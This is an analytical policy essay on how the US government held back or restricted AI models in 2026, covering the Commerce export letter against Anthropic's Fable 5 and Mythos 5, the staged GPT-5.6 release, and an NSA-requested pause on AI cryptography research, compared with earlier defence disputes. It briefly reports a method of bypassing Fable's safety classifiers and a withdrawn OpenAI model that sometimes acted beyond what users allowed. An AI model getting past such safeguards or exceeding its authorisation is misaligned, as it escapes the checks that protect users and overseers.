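Radar interference depends on where the turbines stand and which radars cover the area, so it does not explain a freeze on every project. The Pentagon held up agreements whose terms its own officials had settled, along with dozens of projects that it eventually found harmless. It then endorsed 33 agreements just when the White House needed to show senators about 30. Most likely, a real but local problem gave the administration a respectable reason for a freeze it already wanted.

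Sweden's government also had political views about wind power, so critics could suspect its motives too. But it controlled the permits, said what the harm would be, and refused before construction began. American officials relied on secret evidence against projects they had already approved, and their halt at sea lasted only a few weeks. They were more successful on land, where wind farms could not proceed without the Pentagon's opinion. They delayed hundreds of these projects, some for a year or more, without having to prove that any was dangerous.

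The developers estimated that the freeze had cost them about $2 billion by June 2026. They cannot recover the money because the law they sued under does not allow damages. Some may also lose federal tax credits. Under the tax act of July 2025, a wind farm qualifies for the credits only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or it is running by the end of 2027, and the judge's order came a month after the first deadline.

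## AI models held back in 2026

An American wind developer needs the Pentagon's opinion before the aviation authorities will complete their review. At the start of 2026 AI developers faced no comparable requirement, and the Trump administration had worked to avoid creating one. On his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era requirement that developers submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January to control exports of model weights. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security 2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). Thirteen months later the department imposed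 a control on one company's models that covered more people than the rule had.

The first organisation to hold back a model was a developer, Anthropic, which had found that its new model Mythos was unexpectedly good at discovering security flaws in software. In April 2026 it announced that only a small group of partners would have access, according to a press report republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* puts the group at about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence. Anthropic hoped these partners could repair the flaws Mythos found before criminals and foreign governments learned of them.

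### The order of 2 June

Mythos alarmed officials in Washington, who began drafting an executive order on the most capable models. An early draft would have asked developers to give the government 90 days with a new model. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who had reportedly led opposition to the early draft, said developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

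*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out how the review should work. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the NSA, after consulting other agencies, decides how well a model must do on them to count as a *covered frontier model*. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government the 30 days of access, and together they choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model next.

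The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long they may have it before its public release, so a developer that follows the whole procedure could wait much longer than a month before selling to everyone. Sacks's claim holds only if this second stage is short, or if developers run the government's tests while they are still doing their own.

Developers can refuse to take part, but the NSA can still assess their models and label them, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, has pointed out. A company may never learn how it scored, because officials share the results only "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside could catch a mistake, and that there are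 no public criteria for trusted partners. It recommends having the assessments checked by research centres that work for the government and take no money from AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses more on the risk that the review will miss dangerous models, since a major developer might decline to join or 30 days might be too short.

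The clause that rules out mandatory licensing only stops officials from using the order itself as the basis for a licence. Another clause preserves the departments' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department already had the power to license exports.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few of the cyber defence partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, less than three months after the company had judged that no safeguards were good enough for a general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable's extra protection came mainly from *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that might help an attacker. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. Anyone who got past the classifiers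 might reach some of the abilities reserved for Mythos users.

Three days later, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company gave either model to a foreign national anywhere without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

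Lutnick's export control shut down a domestic product the same evening, whereas the encryption rules of the 1990s took years to weaken the products Americans used within the United States.

The trigger was a reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had found. Lutnick did not describe it in his letter. He wrote that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Some outlets cited anonymous officials who feared that a China-linked group would use the method, but the government has not confirmed this. Officials may have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that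 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce send an "is informed" letter when an item might end up with a military intelligence agency in certain countries. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment, usually about named buyers in China. Using these powers against Anthropic was new, as Mayer Brown, another law firm, explains.

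Export law covers goods, software and *technology*. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The 2025 rule had covered model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive. Commerce therefore seems to have treated the model itself as controlled technology, but Lutnick did not say what item the model was needed for.

Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export. In remote use, a customer abroad sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back. But Commerce had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the technology behind it. Cloud computing companies relied on these opinions, which are still on the department's website. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over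 remote access, presumably because its sponsors think Commerce does not already have it.

The letter's worldwide scope was also a problem, because the military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, while the letter covered a hospital in Norway and a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials grounds to worry about foreign spies, but knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used the rule against all foreigners worldwide.

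Members of Congress objected to the procedure. On 18 June Liccardo and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, confirmed to a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review. His view that "is informed" letters do not need such a review may be enough for the second ground, which exists for those letters, but it is harder to see how it answers the notice requirement attached to the first.

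Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). It had employees in Canada and a contract that entitled it to use the model. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, mainly arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made the request largely moot, and there appears to have been no ruling on either legal ground.

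Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules ended in much the same way. Judges sometimes continue with a case if officials could easily repeat what they did, and Legion could have argued that here. But Anthropic, which had the most at stake and the money for a long lawsuit, chose to comply with the letter and negotiate. No court has ruled on the two grounds, so Commerce can use them again.

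### How the controls ended

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic's foreign staff and more than 100 trusted partners (American companies and federal agencies) use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, which therefore stayed offline longer than Mythos 5. This fit the government's approach, since the partners were known organisations, whereas anyone could use Fable.

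On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the company will give officials early access, lend them technical staff during testing and provide computing power for government research.

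These commitments include most of what the executive order had described as voluntary four weeks earlier. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might well have agreed to much of this anyway, but it could now lose its main product if it broke the promises. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The letter also did not protect the customers whose businesses had stopped.

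Anthropic also changed the product slightly. It trained a new classifier that, by the company's measurements, blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The reason for an immediate worldwide ban is hard to understand if the government's own testers thought that of the old safeguards.

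### GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that handles science policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which relied on an unnamed source, called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

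OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company sent officials the names of customers and the officials commented on them, so the government did not choose the list alone. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the staged release. It said this should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It had agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. The strongest version, Sol, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers during tests, but had not turned them into a complete working attack on its own. By OpenAI's own rules, the model was below the most serious level of cyber risk.

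CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July, and the release began that day (Quartz, 2026). The public got access 13 days after the first partners. OpenAI might not otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June, but it said that a staged rollout was not its preference.

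An unnamed source told Axios that the government had approved OpenAI's release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official's denial: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that all testing is voluntary. This is legally correct, but developers also wait for the Federal Aviation Administration's finding on a wind turbine, even though the agency cannot forbid one. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best model in an evening, so launching before the tests were finished would have been reckless.

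The public record does not show how much the defence establishment was involved in either decision. The Commerce Department sent the letter to Anthropic, the White House made the request to OpenAI, and a civilian agency ran the only tests that have been publicly described. Anthropic said it had dealt with "relevant national security agencies" during the spring but did not name them.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

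Critics of the June letter complained about its motive and its method. Caffier (2026), in *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted*, reported that Anthropic staff suspected the government was punishing the company. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic and had declared it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, on evidence that the US District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

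Anthropic argued that the reported method revealed nothing special about Fable. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the most worrying result in the Amazon report, including its own small, cheap Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others could check it, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also said that no developer can yet make a model that nobody can trick, so recalling models over narrow failures would put every new model at risk.

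The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem first. According to Anthropic, the government had provided only verbal evidence by the time the letter arrived.

Kessler defended the decision at the July hearing, S&P Global reported. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government assesses the risks of frontier models itself, and that CAISI does this work within Commerce. Asked about ad hoc enforcement, he said he expected more rules on releases, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

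There is also a reasonable argument for the shutdown that the government did not publish. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so officials who heard that somebody had got past the classifiers could not know at once how much further that person might get. Turning the model off for a few days while they found out would have been defensible. This argument gets weaker with each day of the 18-day shutdown, particularly since Anthropic says its own review soon showed the method to be minor.

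The treatment of GPT-5.6 is evidence against the view that officials acted only out of hostility to Anthropic. OpenAI had better relations with the administration but still had to wait. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" ability, and that this was now normal for models of that strength. But OpenAI received a polite request before its launch, whereas Anthropic was threatened with prosecution after its own and lost existing customers. The difference could reflect a grudge, or the fact that Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Commerce never said what standard it was applying.

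The government's method is therefore easier to criticise than its motive. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the AI laboratory at the Wharton business school, called the government's use of old powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, described an informal system without consistent rules or firm limits on the state. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

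### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the tests and the voluntary framework, which might have supplied the missing rules. Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the White House had instead worked on them with companies behind closed doors. Lawmakers were still calling the approach "ad-hoc".

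Officials finalised the framework that month. According to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), which cites Axios, the review covers only closed models, whose developers keep tight control of them. Developers who publish their weights would be exempt. One practical reason may be that the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their makers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. If the report is right, the review burdens only the companies that could still withdraw a model after finding a problem, since published weights cannot be recalled.

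On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The order provides for access only to covered models. The NSA can argue that it has to examine a model to tell whether it is covered. Even so, developers who expected a review of a few exceptional models might find that every release goes through the agency.

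The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders could not establish which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable before its launch.

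The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined in a letter to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a published test would show attackers which abilities worry the NSA and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify. A company's rivals and customers could learn how long a review lasts, or what happens when officials object to a release, without learning anything about hacking. The closest precedent is the secret list that American patent examiners use to pick out sensitive inventions, but that system is governed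 by a published statute with fixed terms, and the government reports each year how many secrecy orders it has imposed.

### Reported refusals

The government may have gone further in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a forum post, reproduces an Axios article of 6 December which reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The article adds, "The administration has rejected or pulled back several models." The forum user compares this to a secret regulatory regime and mostly approves of it.

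Nobody has confirmed the claim on the record. The article draws on a week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco, but the writer does not attribute the claim to anyone, even an anonymous official, and gives no model, company or date. The forum user attributed the rejection to the NSA, while Axios attributed it only to "the administration", which could mean Commerce or the White House.

The sentence may refer only to models already known to have been held back. The administration had publicly held back three in June, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and a journalist could fairly call that several. However, the word "rejected" fits none of them, and the surrounding passage is about unreleased models. The other reading is that officials privately told one or more companies not to release a model, and the companies obeyed. That would contradict the White House's statement in July that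 releases are entirely the companies' decision, unless officials count such refusals as advice.

Outsiders would find it hard to recognise a secret refusal, because developers also hold models back for their own reasons. In September OpenAI dropped the release of a new version of its Astra model because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, meaning that it sometimes did things its users had not allowed (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). There is no evidence that the government was involved. But if the NSA had objected to a model and its developer had quietly agreed, the public would have seen much the same announcement, or none at all.

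The Axios report is plausible, because the order gives the NSA the central role, the companies have strong reasons to cooperate, and by December the government had also asked them to pause some of their research on codes. For now, the report supports only the conclusion that officials have probably influenced more releases than the two disputed in June. We can't tell from it how many models they stopped, or for how long.

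## The 2026 pause in AI research on codes

The report that officials secretly rejected AI models rests on one unattributed sentence. The evidence that the NSA asked AI companies to stop some of their research is better, although most of it also comes from anonymous sources. The request went further than the government's dealings over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which concerned who could use a finished model, because it asked the companies' own researchers to stop studying a subject.

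### What the companies found

Much of the internet's security depends on RSA and elliptic curves, which ordinary computers cannot break in a reasonable time if the keys are long enough. A large quantum computer could break them, though nobody has built one. NIST has therefore adopted *post-quantum* standards, which are based on different mathematical problems, and governments and companies have begun the slow switch to them.

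AI companies were still publishing research on codes in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding threatened a working system. In a passage on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing because the world was just choosing its new standards, which made it a good moment for AI to test them.

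According to the Axios article that interstice reproduced, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article says the talks had been going on since the summer, and that the administration asked the companies to pause.

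The government made part of this public on 2 December, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice the same day. It also quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

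Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The White House shared the statement on social media along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

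Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected, or whether the findings weaken them slightly or break them completely, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) pointed out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). The secret findings are easily confused with papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about *lattices*, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. The attack in those papers would need an impossibly powerful quantum computer to threaten anything in use.

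### Who stopped, and when

The joint statement does not mention a pause. The most detailed account of one is a Reuters report of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It relies on two anonymous sources, who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI research on codes at the NSA's request. Two other outlets had reported parts of the story earlier that week.

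| Company | Reuters' sources | Earlier press reports | On the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On hold since October, according to one source | *New York Times*: paused at the NSA's request | No reply to Reuters |
| OpenAI | Paused; no date given | The Information: paused recently. *New York Times*: at the NSA's request | Referred Reuters to the joint statement |
| Google | Effectively at a standstill since November | None | No reply to Reuters |

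Axios, however, reported on the same day as Reuters that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Accounts of OpenAI also differ. Reuters summarised The Information's article as describing a recent pause, while Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, took it to mean that OpenAI had kept its AI from working on this kind of mathematics. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, wrote that the order to stop came only in the last days before the public warning, which would mean that Anthropic stopped more than a month before it was told to. This is probably a mistake, because Wheatley was mostly summarising Reuters, whose story gives no such date.

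It is also unclear what the companies stopped doing. Anthropic published its lattice papers weeks after it had reportedly paused. Its researchers may have finished the work earlier, or the pause may have covered only attacks on encryption in current use. In the joint statement, the companies also say, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. Most likely they still measure what a model can do but no longer develop promising results as far as they can.

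Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the arrangement. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had been right to claim the power to decide how such work is done and who sees it. He described encryption as a special case, which suggests he would not accept the same claim over the rest of OpenAI's research.

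### The rules under consideration

The NSA has sent the companies proposals to replace the pause with something more permanent. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be legal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Its sources described three measures.

People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on codes. Clearances are normal for contractors who handle government secrets, but the government has rarely required them for theoretical science. Many of the companies' experts are foreign, so the companies would have to seek exemptions or give the work only to American staff. One source said that some cryptographers could have their own results classified and be forbidden to read them. After 1946, the nuclear laws could similarly make a private person's idea a government secret, but they covered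 only one subject, which Congress had defined.

The NSA would also get a first look at any significant finding. This would do researchers little harm if the agency read quickly and then let them publish. But a new weakness is as useful to the NSA's codebreakers as to the staff who protect American communications. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency. It had the same conflict over the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s.

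Finally, the companies would limit their customers' use of AI to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to do this, according to their joint statement. A university mathematician testing a new cipher asks a model much the same questions as an attacker would, so the limits are likely to block both. The limits would therefore restrict academics who never agreed to any pause and whom the NSA could not easily approach one by one. Customers could avoid them by running an open-weight model on their own computers, though these models are usually weaker.

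### The case for a pause

Axios reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. The companies handle their own security, and China cannot steal research that nobody has done. In September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA had accused Chinese AI companies of *distilling* American models (training their own models on the American models' answers) on an industrial scale. Distillation would not reveal unpublished research, which a rival would need a spy or a hacker to get. But it could pass on some of a public model's skill with codes, which is an argument for the customer limits.

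The other reason is the time a fix takes. A company can often repair a faulty program in days, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that uses the algorithm, and the only remedy is to replace the algorithm. The NSA has estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The agency was already pressing operators to move faster before any of this became public. It announced new measures on 1 October under an executive order on cryptographic attacks (NSA, 2026). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that a deadline under the agency's own rules was due on 1 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they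 had intended.

Delay would help even after the switch to new encryption, which does not protect messages recorded before it. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt later. Many of the secrets in them lose their value with age, so an attack in 2032 would do less damage than the same attack in 2027.

These are good reasons for a pause if nobody else is about to find the same weaknesses.

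### The case against

The joint statement gives some reason to think that others will, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. The companies did not say in the statement whether they had found the same weaknesses, though CyberScoop understood that they had. They added that "American labs are not the only research labs." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. If that lead also applies to codes, the pause had already used up about two-thirds of it.

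That calculation is rough, because the companies kept improving their models' general mathematical ability during the pause and could probably catch up quickly if they resumed. A laboratory with less computing power might also need much longer than 90 days. But the public warning made the secret harder to keep. Before 2 December, a foreign researcher could not be sure there was anything to find. Now the American and British governments have confirmed that there is, and Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, has told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

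Soghoian expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies would be free to do the research that Americans could not. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he also argues that the people who defend computer systems need to know more. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they talk. Meanwhile, rumours spread that banks were days from disaster, and bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than 20 per cent of its value, according to Wheatley.

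Defenders may not need the details, however, because an engineer can follow the advice to replace the old algorithms without knowing how they fail. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thinks everyone should have waited more patiently for the lattice findings, which Anthropic had shown privately to several cryptographers before publishing. She praises a new body of independent experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which reported that the attack did not threaten the standards in practice. Such a group could see findings first instead of the NSA, since its members don't spy on foreign messages. But rumours about the lattice findings started before publication, so a group of outsiders may not be able to keep a more dangerous finding secret.

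Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, welcomes closer coordination between the companies, the security agencies and cryptographers. She accepts that some discoveries need careful disclosure, but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that people trust a cipher only because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser also wants designers to choose key sizes that can withstand AI's progress, which is hard to do if nobody measures that progress. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but cryptographers without such an interest have long made similar arguments.

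Her distinction is sound for most research but harder to apply to the few findings that would break a system millions of people use, because once a finding exists someone can steal it, however carefully its owners plan to disclose it. A pause limited to such findings, while research on new standards continued, would address much of her objection. The government has not said whether it asked for this limited pause or a broader one.

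Reuters' sources said that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated to be at a standstill just when old algorithms were under suspicion. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that experts outside the companies also believe controls on research would harm national security.

### The pause and the dispute of 1977–82

The earlier dispute over research on codes is a closer match for the proposed rules than the export controls of the 1990s, which Reuters compared them with, because that dispute also concerned what scientists could discover and publish. It ended with a voluntary system in which authors showed their papers to the NSA.

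In the 1970s anyone with mathematical training could do this research. Diffie and Hellman needed no laboratory, and the next idea could come from any university. In 2026 it is mainly done by a few companies that have unreleased models and the computing power to run them. The NSA could therefore restrict it much more easily, at least inside the United States. The agency also seems to know less about upcoming advances than it did in the 1970s, since the companies had to tell it how far they had got. Outsiders cannot rule out, however, that it already knew of these weaknesses, as it had known of differential cryptanalysis long before academics did.

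The NSA once had to win over professors, universities, a professional society and the National Science Foundation, which refused its first request. The 2026 pause needed the agreement of about three companies, each with a chief executive who can redirect its staff. But every one of them has to comply. An author who refused to submit a paper under the old system exposed only that paper, but an AI company that carried on could find the same weaknesses the others had agreed not to look for, as could a laboratory abroad that nobody had asked to pause.

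The government has more legal power behind its request than it had in the 1970s, but not over research itself. By 1978 the Justice Department had advised that the government could not constitutionally use export rules to make scientists get approval for their ideas, and Admiral Inman's bill to restrict publication failed. Today, no known statute gives the NSA power to stop a private company from studying mathematics. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could take a company's main product off the market in an evening, and it kept the right to do so again. Anthropic's managers, at least, could not treat a government request as mere advice. If the NSA made clearances compulsory, a researcher could challenge the rule in court, and courts have not settled how far the government may restrict the publication of code.

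Compliance was also much faster. More than three years passed between Joseph Meyer's letter of 1977 and the study group's proposal, but Anthropic apparently stopped within months of the first private talks. Fear of Commerce is only part of the explanation. The companies had raised the alarm themselves, and their own services depend on the threatened encryption. They also don't earn their money by breaking codes, so stopping cost them little at first, whereas research on codes was the life's work of Hellman and his colleagues. The request also stayed secret for months. In 1978 two inventors got secrecy orders lifted by protesting publicly, but the researchers affected in 2026 work for companies that had agreed to the pause, and nobody outside knew there was anything to protest.

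### How long a voluntary pause can last

The voluntary system of the early 1980s let authors continue their research, whereas a pause stops it. The companies therefore lose more each month a pause lasts, and they can see rivals catching up. By 5 December, about two months after Anthropic reportedly stopped its work, Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly citing Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

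The pause could end sooner if outsiders discover the weaknesses themselves. In the 1970s, academics found RSA about four years after the British agency GCHQ had found it in secret, although few people were looking. Many more researchers are looking now, with much better tools, and they know there is something to find. If a Chinese laboratory or a university published one of the weaknesses, the American companies would have little reason to hold back.

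A complete stop will therefore probably last months rather than years. The evidence for this forecast is thin, since it comes from a single earlier case in which the researchers never actually stopped. The pause could last longer if the companies decide the subject is not worth a quarrel with the government, or if Commerce threatens to use its export powers again. The NSA's request for a first look at findings is more likely to last, because researchers could accept it for years, as they did the review of their papers.

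## What made security objections decisive

The forecast that AI companies will resume their research on codes within months is based on one earlier dispute. The seven cases that predate AI allow a broader comparison. They contain 11 disputes, because several cases include disputes that ended differently.

| Dispute | Lever | Outcome | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear industry and information, from 1946 | Automatic secrecy; state ownership of material and plants | Private industry blocked, then reshaped | 8 years for industry; the secrecy rules still apply | Demand from industry and progress abroad |
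| Research on codes, 1975–82 | Technical advice, requests, two secrecy orders | DES reshaped; two inventions briefly blocked | Two and six months for the orders; over 20 years for the 56-bit key | Public protest; cheaper computing |
| Encryption products | Export licences | Reshaped; strong versions delayed | About 8 years | Industry pressure through Congress |
| GPS errors | Ownership of the satellites | Reshaped; accurate signal delayed | About 9 years | Regional jamming as a substitute |
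| American satellite images | Operating licences; later purchases and requests | Reshaped and delayed | 1978 to 2020, with several relaxations | Foreign competition |
| South Korean maps | Seat on the permit panel | Blocked, then reshaped | 19 years | Google's concessions; trade talks |
| LightSquared and Ligado | Objections, withheld cooperation, a contracting ban | Blocked | 2011 to the 2025 bankruptcy | Nothing; the company gave up its ground network |
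| 3.1–3.45 GHz band | The military's own study; support in Congress | Blocked | Until at least September 2034 | Still in force |
| Swedish offshore wind | Advice with legal priority | 24 farms blocked | Since November 2024 | Still in force |
| American offshore wind | Order to suspend work | Delayed | About six weeks | Judges |
| American onshore wind | Withheld opinion | Delayed | 14 months before the first approvals | A judge's order and a bargain with senators |

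In five of the 11 disputes, defence establishments blocked a civilian project entirely for at least two years. The five were the American nuclear industry before 1954, Google's Korean maps, Ligado, the 3 GHz band and Swedish offshore wind. In the other six, they won smaller concessions, usually a weaker product or a shorter delay.

### A default of "stop"

In all five long blocks, the project needed approval to go ahead, so every month without a decision helped the objectors.

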